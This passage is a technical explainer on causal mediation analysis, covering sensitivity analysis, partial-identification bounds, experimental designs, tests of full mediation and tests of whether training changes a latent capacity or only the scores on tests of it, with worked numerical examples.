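Varying the assumptions one at a time can miss a combination that overturns the result. Suppose an analyst is confident that reliability is at least 0.8 and that k lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Varying only the reliability gives indirect effects from 0.24 to 0.30, and varying only k gives 0.14 to 0.34. The direct effect is at least 0.06 in both cases, so the analyst might conclude that the course must also work in some other way. But if reliability is 0.8 and k is −0.2, the indirect effect is 0.40 and there is no direct effect. A negative k is possible if, for example, people who find the task hard put more effort into the course.

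Checking the assumptions separately can also make a result look more fragile than it is. If the test were perfectly reliable, a k of 0.48 would remove the indirect effect, but if its reliability is 0.6, it would take a k of 0.80.

The indirect effect also depends on a third quantity, the share of the rise in scores that comes from teaching the test. If that share is half, the course raises the capacity by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and every figure in the table halves. At a reliability of 0.6, the indirect effect then falls from 0.40, which is full mediation, to 0.20, half of the total effect.

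Sensitivity analysis for larger models requires software. In *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*, Thoemmes and Kim (2023) add "phantom variables" to a structural equation model. These variables have no data, and the analyst fixes their effects at chosen values. One phantom variable can act as a hidden confounder and another as a second mediator. When several violations make the grid of results too large to read, Thoemmes and Kim suggest holding some of them constant or averaging over them. The averages depend on which combinations the analyst included in the grid, and many of those may be implausible.

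Varying violations of several assumptions together can show which assumption matters most. Thoemmes and Kim compared the front-door method, which relies on full mediation, with a simple regression of outcome on treatment. Across a wide grid of violations, the front-door estimate was at least as accurate in 27% of cases. When full mediation held but the other violations remained, this rose to 67%.

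### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An analyst who can't defend any particular value for a violation can report every value of the effect that the data and the remaining assumptions allow. Statisticians call this partial identification. In *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) call the bounds of such a range valid if the true effect cannot lie outside them, and sharp if the effect could equal either bound.

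Weak assumptions give wide bounds. If the course is randomised but hidden causes of capacity and success may be arbitrarily strong, the direct effect can lie anywhere from −0.30 to 0.70, whether capacity is measured perfectly or not at all. Ruling out ordinary confounding, while still allowing the cross-world assumption to fail, gave a narrower range of −0.20 to 0.30. Breum and colleagues also considered separable effects, which avoid cross-world comparisons by imagining the treatment as two components, one acting only through the mediator and one acting only directly. With hidden confounding, the sharp bounds on separable effects are the same as those on natural effects.

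Subject knowledge can narrow the range of possible effects more than a better test would. If the course never takes the capacity away from anyone, the direct effect must lie between −0.05 and 0.46, however strong the confounding. If having the capacity also never causes anyone who attends to fail, the direct effect must lie between −0.05 and 0.25 and the indirect effect between 0 and 0.30.

Bounds are also an option when proxies are too coarse for completeness to hold. Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, need only one proxy, W, which the treatment affects only through the mediator. They keep the assumption of sequential ignorability. An outcome bridge function must exist and must never be negative, but the analyst does not have to find it. Without covariates, the steps are:

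1. For each value of W, divide its frequency among the untreated by its frequency among the treated.
2. Multiply the smallest and largest of these ratios by the average outcome of the treated. The missing average E[Y(1, M(0))] lies between the two results.

This works because the missing average equals the bridge function's average among the untreated. The bridge function's average among the treated equals their average outcome, and reweighting each value of W by its ratio turns an average over the treated into an average over the untreated.

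Suppose 80% of people with the capacity pass the test, and 20% of people without it do. Then 62% of attenders and 44% of non-attenders pass. Dividing the non-attenders' rate by the attenders' rate gives 0.71 for passing and 1.47 for failing, and multiplying these ratios by 0.55 puts the missing average between 0.39 and 0.81. The direct effect is therefore between 0.09 and 0.51, and the indirect effect is between −0.26 and 0.16. With one test and no knowledge of its error rates, the analyst can conclude that the course has a direct benefit but can't determine the sign of the indirect effect.

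The calculation requires that the bridge never be negative, which is easy to overlook. With the original test, which 30% of people without the capacity pass, the same calculation gives 0.42 to 0.79. This worse test produces narrower bounds that exclude the true value of 0.40, because its bridge is −0.1 when someone fails. Ghassami and colleagues describe a correction for negative bridges, which here widens the bounds to 0.40 to 0.83, but it requires knowing how far below zero the bridge can go.

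Extra categories in a proxy can widen the bounds, because they create more extreme ratios. In simulations with a three-level hidden confounder, the bounds based on W had an average width of 0.56 when the proxy had three levels and 1.05 when it had seven. The largest possible width was 2.

When a test's error rates may depend on the outcome, the analyst can bound the indirect effect by assuming a plausible range for each rate. For the original course data, suppose that between 75% and 90% of people with the capacity pass, and between 20% and 35% of people without it do. If these rates are the same for people who later succeed and people who later fail, the indirect effect lies between 0.07 and 0.26. If the rates may differ between these groups, it lies between 0.03 and 0.27. Some rates are incompatible with the data. For example, if fewer than about 74% of successful people with the capacity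 passed, the success rate of attenders without the capacity would have to be negative.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. In simulations of 500 people with the medrobust package, the estimated bounds contained the true indirect effect only 12% of the time, because they were narrow compared with the sampling error in each bound. Widening them to allow for that error raised the figure to 93%. This adjustment can change a conclusion. Ghassami and colleagues studied 5,735 critically ill patients and estimated that a heart catheter shortened survival over 30 days by between 0.09 and 2.25 days, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 days to a gain of 0.4, which includes no effect.

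### Choosing a plausible range

The best evidence about a test's error rates comes from a validation study, in which researchers give the test to people whose true status they know from a better measurement. If 40 out of 50 people with the capacity pass, the true pass rate is probably between 69% and 91%. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 86%. Researchers should include people who have taken the course, and record the outcome if errors might depend on it.

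Researchers may have no better measurement against which to validate a test of a claimed capacity. They can still repeat the test to see how much scores fluctuate, but this measures only random noise.

Researchers often use the confounders they measured as a benchmark for unmeasured confounding. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent mental health*, a study of a British cohort, left out each measured confounder in turn and used the resulting changes in the estimates as the plausible range of bias from an unmeasured confounder. In the linear example, if leaving out earlier ability raised the slope by 0.2, the column for k = 0.2 would be a reasonable place to start. The benchmark assumes that the unmeasured confounder is no stronger than the measured ones, which is doubtful if researchers left it out because it was hard to measure.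 A noisy measurement of earlier ability would also make the benchmark too small, because adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding.

Where neither kind of evidence exists, the range has to come from expert judgement. Ohnishi and Li let the analyst express that judgement as a probability distribution, which they combine with the sampling uncertainty in a single interval. They do not treat the sensitivity corrections as something that can be learned from the data. If one expert believes the reliability is 0.6 and another believes it is 0.8, they will estimate the indirect effect as 0.40 and 0.30 respectively, and enlarging the trial will not bring their estimates closer together.

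## Can the design of an experiment replace a measurement of the mediator?

A larger trial cannot show how reliable a test is, but with a different kind of trial, researchers may not need to know. They can hold the mediator fixed, raise or lower it, or remove the part of the treatment that changes it. Some of these designs don't require measuring the mediator, but all of them require assumptions about what the manipulation does.

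### Blocking the mediator

Suppose a treatment raises an outcome by 0.40, but by only 0.10 when researchers repeat the trial with the mediator held at one value for everyone. The 0.10 is a controlled direct effect, and the remaining 0.30 is the eliminated effect. In *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) recommend the eliminated effect to political scientists. For example, people may be less willing to attack a rising nuclear power if it is a democracy, perhaps because a democracy seems less threatening. Asking respondents how threatened they feel would bring back confounding, because researchers do not assign that feeling at random. Researchers could instead tell all respondents the same thing about the country's intentions and measure how much of the effect of democracy disappears.

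The indirect effect could be zero even though removing the mediator lowers the treatment's effect by 0.30. Suppose 60% of people have the mediator whether or not they get the treatment. The treatment raises the outcome by 0.60 for them and by 0.10 for everyone else, so the total effect is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.40. Removing the mediator from everyone lowers the effect to 0.10. But none of the effect passes through the mediator, because the treatment never changes whether anyone has it. The treatment needs the mediator to work well, just as a drug may need an enzyme that it does not produce.

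The eliminated effect equals the indirect effect when treatment and mediator do not interact. In a linear model with an interaction κ and the mediator held at m, it equals the indirect effect plus κ(E[M(0)] − m). In the example, κ is 0.5, E[M(0)] is 0.6 and m is 0, so the extra term accounts for the whole eliminated effect of 0.30. Holding the mediator at a second value would reveal the interaction, because giving everyone the mediator would raise the treatment effect to 0.60 instead of lowering it. The same problem can arise when researchers block a capacity while training a language model.

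### Setting the mediator

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) uses blocking in a two-part trial called the parallel design. Researchers divide participants at random between two experiments. In the first, they randomise only the treatment, which gives the total effect without requiring them to measure the mediator. In the second, they randomise both the treatment and the value of the mediator, which gives the controlled direct effect at each value. If the treatment and mediator do not interact, this direct effect is the same at every value, and subtracting it from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

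The interaction must be absent for each individual, but researchers can check only whether it is absent on average. In the course example, two populations matched on every average, but the indirect effect was 0.15 in one and 0.03 in the other. The parallel design would give a controlled direct effect of 0.10 in both, with or without the capacity, so it would give an indirect effect of 0.15 for both. Imai and colleagues construct a more extreme population in which the design gives an indirect effect of zero when the true effect is 1.

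Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect. For the course, that range is −0.05 to 0.45 if researchers also measure the capacity perfectly in the first experiment, and −0.35 to 0.55 if they do not measure it. With neither a measurement nor a manipulation, the range was −0.45 to 0.55, so the manipulation alone narrows it only slightly.

The design also requires what Imai and colleagues call consistency, meaning that a given level of the mediator leads to the same outcome whether it arose naturally or an experimenter set it. In one of their examples, researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the prefrontal cortex while people decided whether to reject unfair offers of money. All participants wore the same apparatus and could not tell whether it was active, which makes consistency more plausible. But the pulses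 had a larger effect on responses to unfair offers than to fair ones, so treatment and mediator probably interact.

No comparable device can set an ability or a belief to a chosen level. An experimenter might train people until they all seem to have an ability, but confirming that they do would still require a way to measure it.

### Nudging the mediator

Researchers who cannot set the mediator may be able to encourage it to rise or fall. In the second experiment of the parallel encouragement design, they randomise the treatment and also whether each participant is encouraged towards a higher value of the mediator, a lower value or neither. Imai and colleagues apply this design to an experiment on news stories about immigration. A negative story about a Latino immigrant raised the share of anxious readers from 33% to 60% and the share opposed to immigration from 64% to 82%. To find out whether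 the story increases opposition by making readers anxious, researchers could ask some readers to write about an event that made them anxious.

This design assumes that the writing task affects opinions only through anxiety and never makes anyone calmer. Both assumptions could fail, because participants might take a request for bad memories as a hint about immigration, and writing about a fear can relieve it. Even if both hold, the design generally gives only a range for the indirect effect, and it is most informative about people whose anxiety responds to the task. In a population that Imai and colleagues simulated from the original results, the indirect effect under treatment was 0.39 for these people and 0.30 for everyone.

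Random encouragement makes it possible to estimate the indirect effect from a noisy measurement of the mediator without knowing how reliable the measurement is. Suppose that effects are linear and the same for everyone, as in the linear example, where the true indirect effect is 0.40. If the encouragement raises scores by 0.25 and the outcome by 0.20, the effect of the mediator is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. This works because random noise does not change the average difference in scores between groups, and random encouragement is unrelated to any hidden confounder. The treatment raises the mediator by 0.5, so the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

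The weak point is the assumption that the push affects the outcome only through the intended mediator. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), Bullock, Green and Ha welcome experiments on mediators but warn that they cannot remove certain threats to inference, including the difficulty of changing one mediator without changing others. A pep talk meant to raise confidence may also improve mood. If better mood adds 0.05 to the outcome in the example above, the estimated slope becomes 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.0 and the estimated indirect effect 0.50. Steering a neural network, which means adding a direction to its internal activations to strengthen a concept, can have the same problem. Subtle manipulations are less likely to have side effects, but they also change the mediator less, which makes the estimate less precise.

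### Keeping the mediator at its natural value

Researchers cannot observe E[Y(1, M(0))] in an ordinary trial, but the crossover design of Imai and colleagues is meant to let them do so. They first leave a person untreated, then treat the same person while holding the mediator at the value it had in the first period. The design requires consistency and no carry-over, meaning that the first period does not affect the outcome in the second.

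Hiring is one application. In a well-known field experiment, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the invitations to interview. This gives the direct effect of race at the qualifications the researchers invented. The racial gap was larger for better-qualified applicants, so the effect depends on which qualifications they chose. Imai and colleagues propose sending out real résumés of Black applicants, some unchanged and some with a white-sounding name. Each applicant's qualifications then stay at their natural value, and nobody has to measure them. Sending the two versions to different, randomly matched employers also avoids carry-over.

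The résumé design works because qualifications on paper stay the same when the name changes. A course can't be separated from learning in this way, because nobody can attend it and be sure of learning nothing. Carry-over is also a problem when studying opinions. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers a crossover design for surveys that ask people to choose repeatedly between profiles with randomly varied features, and notes that answering one task may change how a person answers the next. Interviewing people again weeks later makes this less likely but costs more.

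### The nicotine-free cigarette

Researchers can also divide the treatment into components instead of manipulating the mediator. James Robins and Thomas Richardson gave the standard example in 2010. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other ingredients of cigarettes cause them without affecting blood pressure. Someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a non-smoker and all the other damage of a smoker. The rate of heart attacks among people assigned to such cigarettes is therefore E[Y(1, M(0))]. A trial with ordinary cigarettes, nicotine-free cigarettes and no cigarettes would separate the effect of smoking through blood pressure from the rest of its effect, without measuring blood pressure. It would also need no cross-world assumption, because every quantity is the rate of heart attacks in an arm that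 could exist. The effects of the separate components are the separable effects that Breum and colleagues bounded.

Suppose that the course's practice exercises build the capacity and that the rest of the course only encourages people and familiarises them with the task. A third arm would get everything except the exercises. Its success rate would be 0.40 in the original population, which gives the correct indirect effect of 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and 0.52 in the second, which gives the correct 0.03. This design can distinguish the two populations, which setting the capacity directly could not do, because each person in the third arm keeps the capacity they would have had without the course.

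The trial always measures what the exercises add. Attributing that gain to the capacity requires assuming that the exercises help only by building the capacity and that the rest of the course does not build it. If the exercises also taught familiarity that raised everyone's chance of success by 0.05, the third arm's success rate in the original population would be 0.35 and the indirect effect would appear to be 0.20. If encouragement made people practise at home, so that 50% of the third arm ended up with the capacity instead of 40%, its success rate would be 0.45 and the indirect effect would appear to be 0.10.

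Comparing average scores on a noisy test between the third arm and the untreated arm can help check the second assumption, but not the first, which concerns the exercises' other possible effects. A researcher needs both assumptions to show that the capacity matters, but a course designer can decide whether to keep the exercises without them.

### Inference from subgroups

Many researchers look for mechanisms in an ordinary trial by comparing the treatment's effect across subgroups. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (Fu and Slough, 2025) reviewed the 2021 volumes of three leading political science journals. Of 222 quantitative articles, 56% reported effects that differed between subgroups, and 82% of those treated the differences as evidence about mechanisms. In one such study, a programme in the Philippines connected villages to state services and made village leaders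 about ten percentage points more likely to report COVID-19 risks. The effect was larger where leaders had initially doubted the government's capacity. The researchers concluded that the programme worked by raising leaders' confidence in the government's competence.

This reasoning appeals largely because it does not require measuring the belief after the programme. Fu and Slough show that it requires two assumptions instead. First, the covariate that defines the subgroups must not change the treatment's effect through any other mechanism. This assumption could fail here because leaders who doubted the government may also have had poorer services to begin with, so that the programme helped them more in practical ways. Second, the outcome must be one that the mechanism affects directly, or at least not a nonlinear transformation of such an outcome.

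The second condition is easy to violate with a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose success on a final task requires 60 points, and the course adds five points to everyone's score purely through encouragement. If 4% of beginners and 20% of advanced learners would otherwise have scored between 55 and 60, the course raises the success rate by 4 percentage points among beginners and 20 among advanced learners. A researcher might conclude that the course builds on an existing capacity, even though the entire effect came from encouragement, which raised both groups' scores equally. Similarly, an event may change every voter's opinion of a politician by the same amount but change the votes only of people who were nearly undecided.

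When both conditions hold, a difference between subgroups shows that the mechanism is active for at least some people. The mechanism may also be active when the subgroups do not differ, either because the covariate has no influence on it or because it helps everyone equally.

Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, tries to estimate the indirect effect using subgroups. The method takes the treatment's average effects on the mediator and on the outcome in each subgroup, then fits a line through these pairs. The slope gives the mediator's effect on the outcome, and multiplying it by the treatment's average effect on the mediator gives the indirect effect. The groups can also be different sites or different doses of the treatment. One of Fu's applications, on the management of shared resources, uses estimates from only six sites.

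As in Morelli and colleagues' method, hidden confounding of mediator and outcome does not bias the slope. The key assumption is that groups with larger effects on the mediator do not also have larger or smaller effects through other mechanisms. A little extra encouragement for beginners would therefore bias this method's estimate too.

Fu's method needs a measured mediator, but random noise in the scores causes little bias because it mostly averages out within each group. The remaining sampling error would flatten the slope, so Fu corrects for it with a version of simulation-extrapolation. A course that teaches the test causes more bias because it raises scores without raising the skill they are meant to measure. In the earlier example of beginners and advanced learners, the slope is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.40. Adding 0.5 to every attender's score leaves the slope unchanged but doubles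 the average gain in scores to 1.0. The estimated indirect effect then becomes 0.80 and the estimated direct effect becomes −0.40, although the true direct effect is zero.

### Showing an effect on the mediator

An even simpler approach is to show only that the treatment changes the proposed mediator. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) found 161 articles with a quantitative test of a mechanism in the same three journals in 2022 and 2023. About 40% took this approach, and only 10% used formal mediation analysis. In one experiment in Chile, an hour-long tour of a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship increased students' support for democratic institutions. Students who took the tour also reported stronger emotions, so the researchers inferred that emotion partly explained the effect.

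Blackwell and colleagues prove that, with a yes-or-no mediator and outcome, randomising the treatment can never rule out a positive, negative or zero indirect effect, even in an unlimited sample. One reason is that the emotion may not affect support for democracy. The other is that averages hide differences between people. If the tour made half the students tenser and the other half calmer, the average change in tension would be zero, but there could still be an indirect effect if tension affected the two halves differently.

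Finding no average effect on the mediator is informative if we assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never moves anyone's mediator in the wrong direction. If the course never removes the capacity and does not raise the share of people who have it, it changes nobody's capacity, and the indirect effect is zero. Likewise, a small average change in the mediator implies a small indirect effect. But a large change does not establish that the mediator affects the outcome. The course raises the share of people with the capacity by 0.30, and under monotonicity the indirect effect could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.30. Blackwell and colleagues show that even knowing the capacity helps people on average would not determine the sign of the indirect effect, because the capacity may not help the people who gained it from the course.

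Monotonicity is plausible for a prompt written to make people angry, but less plausible for a museum tour that may bore some students. When the mediator is a claimed capacity, the null result also has to be about the capacity itself, and a test may be too crude to detect a real improvement.

### Testing whether the mediator explains everything

In *Testing Mechanisms*, Kwon and Roth (2026) test only whether the mediator carries all of a treatment's effect (full mediation), which is an easier question than how much of the effect it carries. Their test requires a randomised treatment and, in its main form, monotonicity, but allows any amount of confounding between mediator and outcome.

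They illustrate it with an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most married men underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. Researchers told a randomly chosen group of men the true figure. Men in both groups then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-search service. The information increased sign-ups and, three to five months later, the share of wives applying for jobs. The service may explain all of the later increase, or the information may also have changed something at home.

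If the information never discourages husbands from signing their wives up for the service, it can only move couples out of the group without the service. Under full mediation, it cannot affect whether women in the couples who stay in that group apply for a job. The share of women who applied without the service must therefore be no higher with the information than without it. In the data it was significantly higher (p = 0.02), so the service does not explain all of the information's effect on applications.

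Kwon and Roth estimate that the information changed whether the wife applied in at least 11% of the couples who would not have signed up with or without it. The average effect in these couples was between 0.11 and 0.18, compared with 0.12 across the whole sample. The estimated minimum stays above zero unless the information discouraged sign-ups in more than 7% of couples. This is good evidence that the information would have had some effect without a job-search service, though it comes from only 284 men.

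The test also works for mediators with several levels. Under full mediation, the treatment cannot increase the share of people who have a given level of the mediator and an outcome in a given range by more than the share it moves into that level. Kwon and Roth applied this to a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. Seven years later, treated women had more control over money and were more likely to work. They were also more likely to have a grandmother living in the home and reported better relationships with their husbands. The test rejected full mediation through the grandmother's presence (p = 0.02) and through the relationship (p = 0.03), but it did not reject full mediation through the two together (p = 0.65). The trial had only 40 randomised clusters. In simulations of that size with a yes-or-no mediator, the test rejected a true hypothesis about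 15% of the time instead of 5%, so the result for grandmothers is weaker than its p-value suggests.

The test often has little power, so a failure to reject full mediation is not evidence for it. In the original course example, two fifths of the benefit is direct, but the test does not detect this, because 6% of people succeed without the capacity in both arms and no other comparison violates the test's conditions. The test has least power when the treatment has a large effect on the mediator, because it could then have changed the mediator for almost everyone.

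*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) tests the stronger hypothesis that treated and untreated people with the same mediator value and covariates have the same average outcome. This should be true under full mediation and no hidden confounding of mediator and outcome. The course fails the test because, among people with the capacity, the success rate is 0.7 for attenders and 0.6 for non-attenders. The method does not assume monotonicity and can handle many covariates and continuous mediators.

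The joint test rejects on the Saudi data (p = 0.004), and on the Pakistani data it rejects for each mediator and for both together (p = 0.013). The last result is compatible with Kwon and Roth's, because there may be other mechanisms that their test could not detect, or the two mediators may explain the whole effect but share hidden causes with the outcome, such as a mother's resilience. The joint test cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, an estimate of the indirect effect that assumes both full mediation and no confounding would be unreliable.

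Passing the joint test would be more informative than passing Kwon and Roth's test, but only in a large study. In simulations where a fifth of the total effect was direct, the joint test rejected 21% of the time with 1,000 people and 84% with 4,000. Confounding and a direct effect can also offset each other. In the simulations, confounding made treated people look worse than untreated people with the same mediator value, and a direct benefit made them look better. Huber and colleagues assume that such effects never cancel exactly.

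### Rejecting full mediation through a noisy measurement

Both tests apply to the variable the analyst uses as the mediator. If that variable is M*, a noisy measurement of the true mediator M, the tests can reject full mediation even when the treatment works entirely through M.

Suppose the course helps only by building the capacity. Whether or not they attended, 90% of people with the capacity succeed and 10% of people without it do. As before, 70% of attenders and 40% of non-attenders have the capacity, and the analyst sees only the results of the test, which has pass rates of 80% and 30%.

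| Share of the whole arm | Attenders | Non-attenders |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed and lack the capacity | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Succeed and fail the test | 0.147 | 0.114 |

Full mediation requires the share in the first column to be no larger than the share in the second. This holds for the capacity but not for the test, so with enough data Kwon and Roth's method would reject full mediation by the test. Some people gain the capacity from the course, fail the test by bad luck and then succeed. They look like people whose outcome improved without a change in the mediator. The joint test would also reject, because among people who pass the test, attenders succeed at a rate of 0.79 and non-attenders at 0.61.

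If the test's error rates are known and depend only on the capacity, the analyst can correct for them before testing for full mediation, as Kwon and Roth show. In the example, the correction recovers the true shares of 0.03 and 0.06, and the apparent violation disappears.

Sorting a graded capacity into a few bins causes a similar problem, because the course may raise someone's capacity without moving them to a higher bin. Kwon and Roth suggest deciding in advance what share of people such small changes could plausibly affect, and rejecting full mediation only if the estimated minimum exceeds that share.

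In the Saudi application, signing up for the job-search service is a recorded choice, so the rejection concerns the mediator itself. In the therapy trial, the wife's rating of her marriage from 1 to 5 is a noisy and coarse measure of its quality. Errors in that measure could have caused the rejection even if better relationships explained the whole effect of the therapy. The original analysis of the trial also treated a grandmother's presence in the home as a sign of family support. The test is evidence against full mediation through her living there, but family support could still explain the whole effect, since a grandmother can help without living in the home.

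## Does training change the claimed capacity or only the tests of it?

Researchers can apply the idea of full mediation to test scores by asking whether a course raises them only by raising the hidden capacity or also by teaching the tests. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, devised a statistical test that can sometimes reveal such teaching, even though the capacity is unobserved, by comparing how much each of several indicators changes.

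### Gains in proportion to the loadings

When one factor accounts for how a set of scores vary together, researchers often assume that treatments change this factor and that it affects later outcomes. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt distinguish a "basic" factor model, which only describes how the scores vary together, from a "structural" one, in which other variables also affect the scores only through the factor and the scores themselves affect nothing. Good fit supports only the basic model. As Imai (2021) noted in a discussion of the test, a factor model does not distinguish a factor that affects the outcome from scores that do.

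In the structural model, the treatment A gives no further information about a score once the mediator M is known. With the earlier equation Xj = τj + λjM + εj, the average score in arm a is therefore:

E[Xj | A = a] = τj + λjE[M | A = a]

Subtracting one arm from the other removes τj:

E[Xj | A = 1] − E[Xj | A = 0] = λj(E[M | A = 1] − E[M | A = 0])

Dividing the treatment's effect on each indicator by that indicator's loading, λj, leaves the treatment's effect on M, so this ratio must be the same for every indicator.

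Suppose two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 on the capacity, and a course raises scores on the first by 0.40. If the course affects scores only through the capacity, it has raised the capacity by 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 and must raise scores on the second by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A rise of 0.35 on the second test, or no rise at all, would contradict the structural model.

A mismatch does not show which tests the course affected directly. In the earlier example with three tests, the loadings were 1, 0.8 and 1.2, and a course that raised the capacity by 0.5 raised the scores by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. If drilling adds 0.4 to the first score, the gains divided by the loadings become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. These figures fit the obvious explanation, that the course taught the first test, but they would also result if the course raised the capacity by 0.9 and lowered the other two scores in some way that did not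 involve the capacity.

The proof does not depend on A being a treatment, so the result also holds when A is an outcome, such as later success. If people who later succeed scored 0.40 higher on the first test than people who later fail, they must have scored 0.20 higher on the second. Hidden causes of both capacity and success do not affect this result, because in the structural model they too are related to the scores only through the capacity.

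### Two versions of the test

One version estimates the loadings from the covariances between indicators, as in the factor model, and then checks whether the differences between groups are proportional to them. It needs at least three indicators and assumes that their errors are independent. If two tests share a format, the estimated loadings will be wrong, and the analyst may reject the structural model for that reason alone. With d indicators and p groups, the analyst compares the test statistic with a chi-square distribution with (d − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom.

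VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's other version doesn't require estimating loadings. It needs only two indicators but at least three groups, such as people who take none, half or all of a course. The differences between groups must be in the same ratio for every indicator. If half the course raises two scores by 0.20 and 0.10, and the full course raises the first by 0.40, it must raise the second by 0.20. With d indicators and p groups, this version has (d − 1)(p − 2) degrees of freedom.

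The version without loadings can miss teaching to the test. Suppose the two tests have equal loadings, and half the course raises the capacity enough to add 0.10 to both scores, while drilling adds another 0.10 to the first. If the full course doubles both effects, the gains on the first and second tests are 0.20 and 0.10 after half the course, and 0.40 and 0.20 after all of it. The ratio is constant, so the data pass. The version that uses loadings would reject with enough data, because equal loadings imply equal gains if the course changes only the capacity.

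### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both versions to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which adds up people's agreement with five statements. Psychologists use it widely, and earlier factor analyses suggested that a single factor explains much of the variation in the answers. Kim and colleagues had used it to study 12,998 participants in the American Health and Retirement Study, and found that people in the top third of life satisfaction had a 26% lower risk of dying over four years than people in the bottom third.

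For four of the five statements, greater agreement was associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was 2%, and the interval easily included zero.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt compared people who died with people who survived, using loadings, and obtained a statistic of 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). The test without loadings required more groups, so they also divided people by how much they had exercised before the study. This gave a statistic of 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom. Both results are overwhelming evidence against the structural model.

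They conclude that no single variable called life satisfaction underlies all five answers and accounts for their relation to mortality. The scale may still be a useful summary of several aspects of satisfaction. Dropping the fifth statement might make the rest consistent for mortality, but not necessarily for other outcomes.

The result also does not show that the individual attitudes affect survival. Death was not randomly assigned, and the tests did not adjust for age or health. Older people may be more reconciled to their past and are more likely to die, which would weaken the link between the fifth answer and survival even if none of the attitudes had any effect. Randomising a treatment rules out this explanation, so a mismatch is easier to interpret.

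### What a rejection or a pass means

In a randomised trial, a rejection shows that the treatment did more than shift one factor with fixed loadings. It may have taught participants how to do some of the tests, or changed a second ability that some of the tests also require. With several latent variables, the gain on each test is a weighted sum of the changes in those variables, and this model can be tested only if there are more tests than latent variables. Three tests of two abilities, for example, leave only one constraint to check. VanderWeele (2024), in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, lists causal relations between factors as a further problem, because if one ability affects another, scores from a single occasion can look as if they have only one source.

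A treatment can also change the loadings. Suppose a course teaches a trick that lets almost anyone solve the problems on one test. Scores on that test then depend less on the capacity, and the course helps weak students more than strong ones. A treatment may also change the factor researchers find in the whole population. If half of all people have taken a course that adds one point to two particular tests, the course adds 0.25 to the covariance between those tests, and a factor analysis will tend to give them larger loadings.

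A pass is weaker evidence than a rejection because the test has little power in studies of ordinary size. Suppose that scores and capacity each have a variance of 1, two tests of the capacity each have a loading of 0.8, and drilling adds 0.2 standard deviations to scores on one of them. With 100 people in each arm, the comparison would detect the drilling only about 40% of the time, even if the analyst knew the loadings exactly. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 280 people in each arm.

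Even an unlimited sample would not reveal a course that inflates every score in proportion to its loading. For example, if all the tests use multiple-choice questions and depend on them equally, a course in answering such questions could raise every score by the same amount and satisfy the condition. The condition also holds trivially if a treatment changes no scores, because every ratio is then zero.

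VanderWeele and Vansteelandt suggest accepting the structural model as an approximation only after it has passed tests with many treatments and outcomes. Until then, they recommend analysing indicators one at a time as well as together, a practice that reviewers often criticise.

### Measurement invariance and effects on single questions

Psychologists usually approach this problem through measurement invariance, which means that indicators relate to the factor in the same way in every group and on every occasion. They add requirements in steps:

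- Configural invariance: the same indicators belong to the same factor.
- Weak invariance: the loadings are also equal.
- Strong invariance: the intercepts are also equal, so people with the same capacity have the same expected score.
- Strict invariance: the error variances are also equal.

If strong invariance holds between the arms of a trial, average scores can differ only because average capacity differs, and the gains on the tests must be proportional to their loadings. Weak invariance is not enough, because a course that adds ten points to everyone's score on one test changes that test's intercept but not its loading.

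Invariance between arms concerns only the treatment and, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out, does not ensure that all the indicators have comparable relations with later outcomes. A factor-model estimate of an indirect effect depends on both conditions, because the analyst uses the scores to estimate the treatment's effect on the capacity and the capacity's effect on the outcome.

Recent work on experiments with latent outcomes makes the same assumption explicit. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) calls it an exclusion restriction, under which the treatment must not affect measurement errors. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) also assumes that treatment affects the observed data only through the latent outcome.

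Other models allow the treatment effect to vary from question to question. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) takes this approach to antidepressants, which may relieve some symptoms more than others. In a simple version, the log odds that a person reports symptom q are:

M + bq + (β + ζq)A

Here M is the person's severity without treatment, bq describes how common the symptom is, β is the average effect of treatment and ζq is the extra effect on that symptom. Analysing all the questions together avoids a separate significance test for each one.

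This version gives every question the same loading, which can mislead. In the example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, a course that worked only through the capacity raised one score by 0.40 and the other by 0.20. An analyst who assumed equal loadings would conclude that the course had a special effect on the first test. Unequal effects are evidence against the structural model only if they remain after the analyst adjusts for unequal loadings.

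### A hundred days of practice

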